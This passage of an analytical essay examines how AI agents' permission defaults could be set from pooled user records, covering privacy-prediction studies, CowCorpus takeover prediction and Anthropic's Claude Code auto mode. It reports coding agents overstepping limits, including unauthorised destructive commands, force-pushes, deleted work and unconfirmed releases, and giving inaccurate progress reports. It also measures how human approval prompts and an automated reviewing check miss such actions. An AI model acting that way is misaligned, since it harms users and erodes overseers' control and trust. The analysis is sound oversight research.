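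If each question costs 50 cents, the no-history model is the best of the three options only when a wrongful disclosure costs between about $1 and $3. With the full history, the range is about 70 cents to $7. A stricter cut-off would make the model useful when wrongful disclosures cost more, but it would also ask more questions.

Other people's decisions contributed nothing to the 66.9%, because a filter cannot match a user to others before she has made any choices. The language model had to rely on her demographics, her stated attitudes and its general knowledge of what people consider private. The result therefore doesn't show how well a pooled default would work for a new user.

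The obvious test would be to predict that she would give the most common answer among people who had faced the same request. Flemings and Annavaram (2026) ran a similar test on the same data in *PrivacySIM*, using 200 of the participants and ten questions for each, and keeping all four possible answers. Predicting the most common answer to each question was right 54% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given each person's stated privacy attitudes and experience with AI, was right 42.7% of the time.

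The most common answers had a small advantage in this comparison because Flemings and Annavaram calculated them from everyone's responses, including those of the person being predicted, although one vote in 60 or so would rarely change the result. The larger advantage was that they came from real decisions about the same requests, while Gemini was given no decisions. A company with pooled records would have that advantage too, so the result suggests that those records are a better basis for first-day defaults than a sign-up questionnaire about privacy. Even so, the most common answer was wrong for nearly half of the decisions. Demographics helped least across the studies that recorded them.

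*Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes population data as the usual remedy for a cold start. A statistical model fitted to other users' choices provides a first estimate, which can account for the new user's characteristics. The paper instead gets the first estimate from a language model, using a description of the choice and whatever is known about the user. This improved accuracy on all seven of its datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points over starting with no information. It was useful only for a deployment's first users, so a company would need it mainly before it had collected records from other people.

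The user's own first few answers made the largest difference in Wu and colleagues' test. Having a history of one to four queries instead of none raised accuracy by 10.8 points, more than all the later queries combined. Since a query could involve several pieces of data, those first queries probably included about eight decisions per person. The researchers don't say whether they limited the filter to the same few answers. If it still had each person's full record, the 77.7% is too optimistic for a new user.

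A few of a person's answers can help a lot in predicting the others, because many people are consistent. In the entertainment and smart-home domains, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or denied everything, but only 32% to 44% did in shopping, finance and travel. Past answers also improved predictions in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), where a language model condensed each person's earlier survey answers into a short written profile. Predictions based on the profiles were up to 87% accurate, and 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than those of a language model with no information about the person.

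### The answers left out

Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which left out more than half of the answers people gave. When the task needed the data, 33.8% of answers were "always share", 10.7% were "never share", and the other 55.5% were some form of "ask me next time".

Leaving these answers out changes what the default would be. The researchers list the responses for 26 combinations of domain and tool, such as email in travel or tax software in finance. "Always share" is more common than "never share" in all 26, so a majority vote between those two answers would let the agent share data with every tool without asking, including banking and tax tools. When all four answers are counted, "Yes, but ask me next time" is the most common in 16 of the 26 combinations, and it accounts for about half of the answers for both banking and tax tools.

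People who agreed to share still differed on whether they wanted to be asked again. For Apple Music, more than 98% of the answers were some kind of yes, but 30.2% of them were "Yes, but ask me next time". An agent that stopped asking because nearly everyone said yes would ignore what almost a third of people had requested.

The 85.1% is the model's accuracy at predicting permissions for people who had already settled on one. A stop-and-ask default depends on whether the user wants to be asked, which the model never had to predict. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents leave uncertain cases to the user, and this might mean that many of the people who wanted to be consulted would be asked. But they didn't check whether the model's confidence was low on the requests where people had said they wanted this. They have released their data, so others could check.

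These answers may overstate how often people want to be asked. Choosing "Ask me next time" is easy in a study where the agent never asks again. People who had to answer the same question every day might soon switch to "always", and a vignette study can't measure how many would.

### People the model predicted badly

The combined model predicted some people's decisions much more accurately than others'. Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst (36 people). Ranking people by accuracy exaggerates such a gap, because some end up at the top or bottom by luck. If every prediction had the same 85% chance of being right, with about 42 decisions per person, the best fifth would still average roughly 93% and the worst 77%. The actual gap is nearly twice as wide, so much of it probably reflects real differences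 between people.

In the worst-predicted group, an average of about 31% of the data the model would have shared was data the person had said never to share. These users had somewhat shorter histories, and their choices tended to vary more between domains. One participant generally shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but refused for social, finance and shopping tasks, and the model predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time. Trust in AI, frequency of use and privacy concern did not differ significantly between the best- and worst-predicted groups, so a company couldn't easily use a questionnaire to identify in advance the people its defaults wouldn't suit.

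Decisions borrowed from other users were part of the problem. The filter's confident recommendations were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted group and 89.5% for the worst-predicted. The combined model followed almost all of the correct recommendations and most of the wrong ones. The recommendations had much the same format in the prompt as the user's own past decisions, which may have made it hard for the language model to give them less weight. Labelling them as other people's choices might help, though Wu and colleagues recommend filtering out the unreliable ones instead. In a shopping experiment, other people's limits were poor predictors even on average.

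In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread with phone permissions. They collected 14,682 decisions and 307 people's short statements of their privacy preferences. Language models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of tasks, but agreed with some individuals only 27% of the time. Adding a person's statement to the prompt improved agreement for some people and reduced it for others.

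When Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the decisions where they had disagreed with the model, the participants preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Seeing the model's reasons may have swayed them, but some of the errors in Wu and colleagues' results may also be answers that people would have changed on reflection.

An agent can avoid some of these errors by acting only when the user's past decisions clearly settle a request. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks whether an earlier decision implies the answer to a new request. If a user has allowed a bank to see her full Social Security number to open an account, the system allows the same bank to see part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier decision settles the request, it asks her. The system reduced a combined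 measure of error on approvals by up to 40.6% compared with a language model that simply read the same history. It worked with as few as 20 past requests, but a new user doesn't have any.

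## Predicting when web users take over from an agent

Participants in Wu and colleagues' study said what they would let an imaginary assistant do, whereas CowCorpus, a dataset from February 2026, records what people did while a real agent worked in their browser. It covers 20 people and 400 browsing tasks, in which the agent took 2,748 steps and the people took 1,476. The CowCorpus researchers trained models to predict, at each step, whether the person was about to intervene. If such predictions worked for people outside the dataset, a company could use them to decide when a new user's agent should stop and ask.

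The participants used a Chrome extension described in *CowPilot* (2025). The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, proposed each click or text entry before carrying it out. The user could let it continue, pause it, reject the action or take over, and could hand back control at any time. Each participant did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing, such as comparing products or planning a trip.

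The participants and setting were atypical. Participants were 20 to 30 years old, already knew something about AI agents, and received $10 for the session. The researchers asked them to work with the agent, which may have encouraged them to intervene more than they would at home. They could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some of the agent's worst runs are probably missing from the data.

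### Four styles of intervention

The researchers described each person's behaviour with four measures: how often they step in (frequency), how much of the work they then do (intensity), how far into the task they step in (position), and whether they return control to the agent afterwards (handback). Suppose a user takes over at step 8 of a 20-step task, does three steps and hands back control, then takes over again at step 15, does two steps and hands back control. She has stepped in twice, done a quarter of the work, started 40% and 75% of the way through, and handed back control both times.

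Grouping users with similar measures produced four styles. Hands-off users watch and never step in. Hands-on users watch the agent closely and intervene often, while collaborative users share the task with it. Takeover users rarely step in, but when they do, they take the task away from the agent.

Counting interventions would miss some of these differences. A user who fixes one field and hands back control seems willing to let the agent continue, but a user who finishes the task alone may have lost confidence in it. Users' styles were fairly consistent from task to task, so they could help predict what a known user will do, but not what a new user will do.

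### How well the models predicted takeovers

At each step, a model predicted whether the user would intervene, based on the task history so far, a screenshot and a text outline of the web page. The researchers left out the hands-off group and used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing. Users intervened at 37 of the test steps.

The researchers divided the data by task, not by person, so the same people could appear in both the training and the test data. The results therefore don't show how well the models would predict interventions by new users.

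The table compares the main models with two trivial rules. The numbers of interventions caught and false alarms are calculated from the rates the researchers report. F1 combines the share of interventions a model caught with the share of its warnings that were right, and equals 1 only if both shares are 100%.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 | F1 on interventions | Perfect Timing Score |
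|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 37 | 214 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 36 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 59 | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 85.3% | 8 | 8 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma model, an open model from Google, was exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention, because eight of its 16 warnings were right and eight were wrong. Training helped, since GPT-4o also caught eight interventions but raised 36 false alarms. The trained model still missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

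Those misses make the model a poor basis for letting an agent proceed. Users intervened at 29 of the 235 steps where it gave no warning. That is about 12%, only slightly below the 15% rate for all steps and about twice the 6% break-even for the routine reply to a supplier.

The researchers report that training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the untrained versions of the same two open models. The untrained models were far less accurate than a rule of never predicting an intervention. Untrained Gemma was right at only 23.9% of steps because it predicted an intervention at almost every step.

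Prompting also produced a similar F1 without training. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two examples and had it reason before answering, its F1 on interventions rose to 0.318, slightly above the trained model's 0.302. It caught 21 of the 37 interventions but raised 74 false alarms. F1, like accuracy, doesn't account for whether a missed intervention or a false alarm is worse.

### Scoring the timing

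A warning one step early may still be useful, but one ten steps early is mostly a nuisance. The Perfect Timing Score therefore penalises mistimed predictions, including early ones. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a first warning at the step where the user takes over earns 1 point, and each step of error halves the score. If the user takes over at step 8, a first warning at step 7 earns 0.5, one at step 5 earns 0.125, and no warning earns nothing. A model that warns at every step gives its first warning at step 1, so it earns less than 0.01.

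The actual score has an adjustable setting for how heavily to penalise bad timing, but changing it left the ranking of the untrained models much the same. The trained Gemma model scored 0.303 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since superseded, scored 0.293. With only 37 interventions in the test, that difference is too small to mean much. Adding two examples to Claude's prompt cut its score to 0.149, a far bigger difference than the one between the two models.

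When the models had no examples, asking them to reason first also lowered their timing scores, from 0.293 to 0.164 for Claude and from 0.262 to 0.237 for Gemini. The researchers suggest that people often step in on intuition, and that a model looking for a logical justification warns too late. In another test, giving Claude the record of what the user had already done raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 81.4%, but its average F1 score across interventions and other steps rose only from 0.43 to 0.45. This kind of history would at least be available on a user's first day, once she had taken over a few times.

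### A model for each style

The researchers then took LLaVA, a smaller open model already trained on all users' data, and further trained a separate copy on data from each of the three groups that intervened. For the hands-on and collaborative groups, each group's own model predicted its behaviour best. But the hands-on group's model predicted the takeover group's interventions better than the takeover group's own model did.

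The likely reason is a lack of data. The takeover group had only 11 interventions in 131 steps, while the hands-on group had 37 in 296. Eleven examples are too few to learn reliably what bothers these users, and the hands-on group's more frequent interventions show the agent's mistakes more clearly. This is some evidence that a small group can benefit from other people's records, as partial pooling assumes.

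This result is weaker evidence about what users would permit an agent to do. Both groups may have reacted to the same agent failures, so the hands-on model could predict that a takeover user would step in when the agent got stuck, even if the two groups disagreed on whether an agent may share an address or pay a bill.

### The live test

To test whether the predictions helped in practice, the researchers built the style-specific models into a new version of the extension, PlowPilot. It prompted users only when the model predicted that they were likely to intervene, rather than checking with them throughout. Only four of the original 20 participants accepted an invitation to return, so the researchers recruited 12 new people. The 16 participants' ratings were on average 36.8% higher than those for the original system across six questions, including how much control users felt they had and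 whether the agent followed their preferences.

Users rated the original system 4.05 out of 7 on whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, and rated PlowPilot 5.25. They also gave PlowPilot 5.75 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. The difference in speed ratings is sizeable, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions. The four returning participants had chosen to come back and had already practised with the old version. The 12 new participants had used neither version before, so they had no earlier ratings to compare with.

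The researchers pooled the two groups because they found no significant difference between them. With only four people in one group, such a test would detect only large differences. For two of the six questions, they report only that the p-value was above 0.01, although the usual cut-off is 0.05.

The study also doesn't show whether the predictions caused the improvement. PlowPilot interrupted people less, and they might have liked any version that did so. Comparing it with a version that asked equally often but at random moments would have tested this. That comparison would be useful because the general LLaVA model from which the researchers built the style-specific ones had predicted only eight of the 37 interventions. The ratings also don't show how often the agent did something the user would have refused.

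### A broken menu is not a refusal

The CowCorpus participants intervened when the agent had made an error, when they had a preference they hadn't mentioned, or when the web page was awkward to operate. These reasons have different implications for a stop-and-ask default, but a log that records only the takeover doesn't show which one applied.

In a made-up example, 100 users watch an agent order printer paper. Twenty take over because it can't open the delivery-date menu, and three because they don't want to buy from that seller. The log therefore has a 23% intervention rate. If a wrong order is as much trouble to correct as a mistaken reply to a supplier, the break-even is again about 6%, so a default based on the log would make the agent ask every time. But only 3% of users objected to the order itself, which is too few to justify asking.

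Asking wouldn't have helped the other 20 either, because they would have approved the order and the agent would then have got stuck on the menu. The agent needs to operate the menu properly or hand over that step.

Unstated preferences are harder to classify. A user who takes over to choose an aisle seat does not object to the agent booking the flight, but she would not have needed to take over if the agent had asked about seats. Other users' takeovers can show that seats are worth asking about, even if those users prefer different seats.

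What the user does after taking over can suggest why she took over. If she opens the menu and places the same order, she probably objected only to the agent's clumsiness. If she closes the page or picks another seller, she probably didn't want the order. Logs like CowCorpus contain both the user's actions and the agent's, so a company could compare them automatically. The company would still misread some cases, such as a user who types in her own card number because she doesn't trust the agent with it. A one-tap question about why she stepped in would help.

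Studies of other agents have begun to separate these causes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of delegation going wrong, and distinguishes failures to carry out a task properly from failures to stay within the authority the user gave. Tang, Chen and colleagues used a finer classification in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They used a language model to find and label 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back, drawn from 20,574 real sessions with coding agents.

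The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.3% of the episodes and gone beyond the request in 10.2%. It had written faulty code in 17.8% and misdiagnosed the technical problem in 11.6%. An episode could have more than one label. Even the first category mixes permission problems, such as running destructive commands without authorisation, with other failures, such as ignoring a request to reuse an existing to-do list.

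However, in most of the 11 episodes that caused damage that was hard to reverse, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work the developer hadn't saved. A default based on how often people intervene would give these episodes almost no weight because there were so few. The language model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so the count of 11 is uncertain.

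### Predictions from larger logs

CowCorpus is small, and coding agents have produced much larger logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions and the interruptions in them, but doesn't predict when a user will interrupt. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses part of that log and two other collections to train a small model that checks each action before a coding agent carries it out.

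The model can let the action go ahead, send it back with advice if the agent can fix the problem alone, or pause until a person supplies missing information, authorisation or a preference. In the printer-paper example, the stuck menu would call for advice and the unwanted seller for a pause.

Zhao and colleagues trained the small model on judgements from a larger "teacher" model. The teacher was given each proposed action and what happened afterwards, and judged whether an intervention would have helped. The small model received only what an agent would know beforehand. The researchers used a judgement only if it was correct and knowing the outcome had raised the teacher's confidence in it. A company could use reversals in a similar way, by training a model to recognise emails that users later tried to recall.

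On 1,243 test cases, the two versions of the small model reached F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.79 for spotting actions that needed an intervention. The tasks are too different to compare these scores directly with the 0.302 in CowCorpus. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote most of the labels, and human auditors rejected about a quarter of the interventions it proposed. The labels mark where an intervention would help finish the task, but a user might also object to an action that helps finish it.

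Cases where the agent needed a person were also scarce, so Zhao and colleagues added moments when coding agents had stopped to ask the user something. The agents chose those moments, so a model trained on them could inherit the agents' habit of not asking about things that users would have liked to decide. The larger dataset therefore helps predict when a pause would be useful, but adds little evidence about what other users would refuse.

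### Records of an older agent

Even a correctly labelled takeover reflects how a particular agent behaved. Once a developer fixes the delivery menu, the 20 takeovers it caused no longer help predict new ones, though the three objections to the seller may still be valid. If the default were based on the old total, the agent would keep asking users about a problem that had been fixed.

The logs that Tang and colleagues studied show this kind of change. The rate at which developers pushed back per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work made up a falling share of the episodes, while failures to follow instructions and inaccurate progress reports made up a growing share. Part of the change may reflect different users and tasks, but the direction was the same in code editors and command-line tools. Anyone relying on records from early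 2025 would therefore probably overestimate how often users need to step in, and give too little weight to whether the agent follows their instructions.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports rapid improvement on tasks such as web navigation, with agents sometimes outperforming people. But the same agent can still succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Two users with identical wishes can therefore leave different records because one saw a bad run. Collaborative filtering might then assign them different preferences.

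A record of an intervention is more useful for predicting responses to a new agent if it includes the reason. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built a simulated user from each of 89 recorded coding sessions to test how the same person might respond to a new agent. Each simulated user tracks what the person wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request, rather than replaying their messages. If the real user complained that an agent committed code too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

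They tested the simulator with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. A good simulator should give the second agent better results, after allowing for how many messages the user had to send. This one did so in 52 sessions and did the opposite in 23. A simulator built around the user's original messages didn't reliably favour the second agent. When the new agent departed from the recording, that simulator mostly accepted what the agent did or told it to carry on.

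The method still makes many mistakes. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user never requested. It also models each person from that person's own session, so it doesn't show that one user's reasons apply to another. But a company that records why a user intervened, such as "objected to paying before seeing the delivery cost", can reuse that information with a better agent, which it soon couldn't do with a record like "took over at step 12".

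### Users who never step in

The researchers left the hands-off group out of training and testing because it contained no interventions to predict. That was reasonable for comparing how well models predict the timing of interventions, but the remaining records make users look more inclined to intervene than they are, which is a problem when setting a default for everyone.

Suppose two-thirds of a company's users sometimes step in, objecting to 8% of the agent's routine replies to suppliers, and the other third never object. If the agent sends the same number of replies for each user, the overall objection rate is about 5.3%. With a break-even rate of about 6%, the agent should ask by default if the company counts only the first group, but not if it counts everyone. Leaving out the users who never object therefore changes the default for all new users, including those who would rather not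 be disturbed.

Counting the hands-off users as satisfied could also be wrong. USC RASC, a robotics group at the University of Southern California, treats an expert's decision not to intervene as a sign that the robot was doing well enough. This is plausible when an expert is watching a robot arm and can stop it at any moment, but not when a user has left the agent to work alone.

People who are watching can also miss things. In a user study in *Babysitting AI Agents*, participants who had never experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it less noticeable than those who had experienced it did. People new to agents may therefore stay hands-off partly because they don't know what to look for. To find out, a company could occasionally show hands-off users an action the agent has just completed and ask whether they would have wanted to be consulted first.

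## What approval clicks in Claude Code show

CowCorpus recorded 20 people, but Anthropic can observe far more through Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked developers by default to approve these actions one at a time, so Anthropic has a very large record of approvals, refusals and interruptions. It has published summaries of that record, and in August it cited them as a reason to stop asking by default.

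### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

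Anthropic thinks people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and a turn without approval prompts probably contains more actions to interrupt. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, five months before publication. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so part of the difference may come from comparing heavy users with everyone else.

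A default trained on approval clicks would give disproportionate weight to beginners. A developer might click approve hundreds of times in her first month and hardly at all in her third, without having changed her mind about what the agent may do.

Many interruptions, like the takeovers caused by a broken delivery menu, also reveal little about which actions a user would forbid. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

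Anthropic's privacy protections also limit the data. Its researchers could not read the underlying sessions. Claude classified the activity and grouped similar cases, and the system left out groups with too few actions or customers. This protection is looser than differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a result can reveal about any one person. The method works well for counting how often people interrupt, but a rare and very harmful kind of action could fall below the minimum group size and be left out of the results, even though a default needs to handle it correctly.

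### Approving by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The two rejection rates measure somewhat different things. In Anthropic's documentation, the button for turning down a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. Rejecting a plan is therefore closer to a correction than a refusal. A plan also describes the whole task, while with permission prompts a user may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day about single commands. Responses to plans are probably the better training labels, because people seem to read the plans, and they explain what was wrong when they reply.

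Developers could read every command and still approve 97% of them, because most commands are routine and a developer who has just approved a plan has good reason to allow its steps. To test whether they were reading, Anthropic needed commands that any careful reader would refuse.

A coding study recruited 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, the automated check Anthropic was proposing to replace prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

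The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is far below the rate in the small study by Zhou and colleagues, where people identified 35 out of 40 errors while checking an agent's work on a task they could follow.

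If people miss this much, many of the actions recorded as approved could be unwanted. If users refuse only actions they object to, the refusal rate is p × d, where p is the chance that a user objects to an action and d is the chance that they notice and refuse it when asked. A 3% refusal rate then implies that p is 3.75% if d is 0.8, but 22% if d is 0.136. For Claude Code, 22% is surely too high, since most commands are harmless, but we can't rule it out from the approval records alone.

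A single approval is weak evidence too. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are unwanted, and users approve 86.4% of those and 97% of the rest. An approval then lowers the chance that an action was unwanted only from 2% to 1.8%, while a refusal raises it to about 8.5%. Refusals are therefore much more informative, but there are few of them.

Some designers treat frequent approval as a preference for fewer check-ins. *Hedwig* (2026), a research system for coding agents, stopped pausing on low-risk plans because a simulated user had a 95% approval rate. The average Claude Code user approves even more often. *Hedwig* still pauses before touching security-sensitive files, however often the user has approved other things.

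### What a prompt is worth

The table shows how often users would have to object before asking made sense, based on the rule for when to ask, p × L × d > c, and the testers' catch rates. It uses the earlier examples, and an interruption again costs 50 cents. The middle column of percentages uses the testers' overall catch rate, and the last uses their rate after 50 prompts.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Careful user (d = 0.8 or 0.9) | d = 0.136 | d = 0.05 |
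|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | $2 | 28% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| Routine reply to a supplier | $10 | 6% | 37% | never worthwhile |
| Contract emailed outside | $200 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 20 |
| Transfer to a new payee | $2,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 544 | 1 in 200 |

The testers were judging shell commands, so people might do better with their own bank transfers. But even where asking is still worthwhile, it may offer little protection. If one user in 50 would object to the transfer, the expected loss without asking is $40. With d at 0.136, asking reduces that loss by $5.44, to $34.56.

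A prompt is worth even less if an automated check has already approved the action. In the tester study, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. If the same rates applied to the transfer, the check would reduce the expected loss from $40 to about $4.40, and asking the user as well would save another 23 cents, which is less than the 50 cents it costs to ask. If the user were careful enough to catch 80% of what the check missed, asking would save about $3.50, well above its cost.

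Someone who clicks "approve" in two seconds also spends less than 50 cents' worth of attention, which makes each prompt seem more worthwhile. But the agent still has to wait for the click, and every extra prompt may make the user less attentive to the next. If d falls from 0.17 to 0.05, a question about the transfer is worth $4.80 less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In that simulation, asking about more actions eventually lets more dangerous ones through.

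### Objections that never reach the record

Even if everyone read every prompt, the records would be incomplete, because a user can refuse an action only if a prompt appears and can halt one only if she is watching. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A lack of objections in those sessions doesn't show that users approved of what the agent did.

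Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything else in the records. Here, the missing value is whether the user would have objected. People who dislike surprises probably leave prompts on and others turn them off, so the recorded answers would exaggerate how often users in general object. The records can also understate objections, because someone who never notices a deleted file won't complain about it.

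In a simpler case, the company knows how likely the agent was to ask about each action. It can then use inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each answer as 1/π answers, where π is the probability that the agent asked. With N actions in total,

estimated objection rate = (1/N) × Σ (o / π)

where o is 1 for an objection and 0 for an approval, and the sum covers the actions the agent asked about.

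Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 routine replies to suppliers. It asks about a random half of the replies for users on a cautious setting, and a random tenth for users on a relaxed setting.

| Setting | Replies | π | Answers | Objections | Weight (1/π) | Estimated objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Relaxed | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The raw records contain 21 objections in 180 answers, or 11.7%. This is above the 6% break-even for such replies, so an agent using this rate would ask every new user before sending one. The weighted estimate is 50 objections in 1,000 replies, or 5%, so an agent using that rate would send such replies without asking. The weighted figure is the right one for a new user who hasn't chosen a setting, assuming she is equally likely to resemble the sender of any of the 1,000 replies.

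The method works here because the agent chose at random within each setting. If the relaxed users had turned prompts off completely, π would be 0 for their replies, so 1/π would be undefined. The cautious users' answers would still give an estimate of 40 objections, but anywhere from 0 to 800 of the other 800 replies could be objections. The overall objection rate could then be anything from 4% to 84%, and reweighting the existing answers would not narrow that range.

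Very small probabilities of asking cause a similar problem. If the agent asked relaxed users about only one in every 400 replies, a single objection would count as 400 and add 40 percentage points to the estimate. Weighting also can't correct careless answers, because it would estimate how often people would have clicked "deny", which is a poor measure of how often they would have objected.

Anthropic had few recorded objections to work with when it tested auto mode before the March release. Its set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped contained only 52 actions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. Auto mode's check missed 17% of them, and nobody can calculate its miss rate on mistakes that went unnoticed.

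Making auto mode the default probably worsens the shortage, because users now see few prompts about actions the check allows. Prompting users about a random sample of those actions anyway, as Chrome does with notification requests, would help only if users read the prompts.

### A default based on consequences

Anthropic used its pooled records to justify changing everyone's default, but the new default doesn't copy what users approved. The approval rates and the tester study were evidence about d in the decision rule, and suggested that the old prompts caught very little. The new rules for individual actions are mostly about L, the harm an action could do.

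Auto mode first applies any specific rules the user has set. The agent can then read files and edit most files in the project folder without further checks, since the developer can usually review and undo those edits. A second AI model reviews most other actions. In the version Anthropic described in March, this model received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might have biased it toward approval.

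The reviewing model follows written instructions to check what a command would actually do and whether the user authorised that. By default, it blocks actions that irreversibly destroy data, send sensitive data outside, weaken security or affect other people's work. For example, if a developer says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server, the check should block it, because the developer may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

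When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

The check makes two passes. In Anthropic's March tests, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. A slower second pass over the flagged actions cut the wrong flags to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more overstepping so that the check would block fewer ordinary actions, and it set this risk tolerance for every user.

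Many developers had created approval rules that allowed almost any command, and auto mode suspends these rules while it is on. If a user tells Claude that a blocked action is allowed, the approval normally covers only that action, according to Anthropic's documentation. This avoids the problem Michael and Roesner identified in agents that apply one decision to all future circumstances.

Even so, most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent. The check usually identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

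Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and later extended it to all plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this in November and listed exceptions for automated runs and organisations using a configuration for US health data. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time.

### How good the check is

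The check misses more mistakes when they depend on what a particular user meant. It missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the tester study and 17% of the real cases of overstepping. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested it on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old experiment files. It approved 13 of the 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed. The three tests used different versions of the check, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

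In most of these cases, the request left out the relevant limit, such as deleting only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added the limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions that the check blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The starting figure is 67% instead of 54% because the check's results varied from run to run, with it approving 10, 13 or 16 of the 24 actions when the limits were missing.

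Other users' records could supply some of these missing limits. If most people object when an agent deletes a colleague's files during a clean-up, the company could add a limit against that to everyone's default. But the company couldn't learn from their records that this user wanted only one project cleaned up. She knows that, so asking her could be more useful than the tester study suggests, if she reads the question.

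The tester study also measured only how many dangerous commands the check caught, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March figure of 0.4% for wrongly blocked actions came from its own employees' ordinary work. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the check blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions, or 37%, although these were unusually difficult cases.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own modes and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged in each mode, so they don't measure how often such actions occurred across all sessions.

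The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to Claude, and agents that stop less often can take on longer tasks. Its announcement promotes this benefit alongside the safety data, reporting that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more sets of code changes. Those users chose auto mode, so it may not have caused all of the difference.

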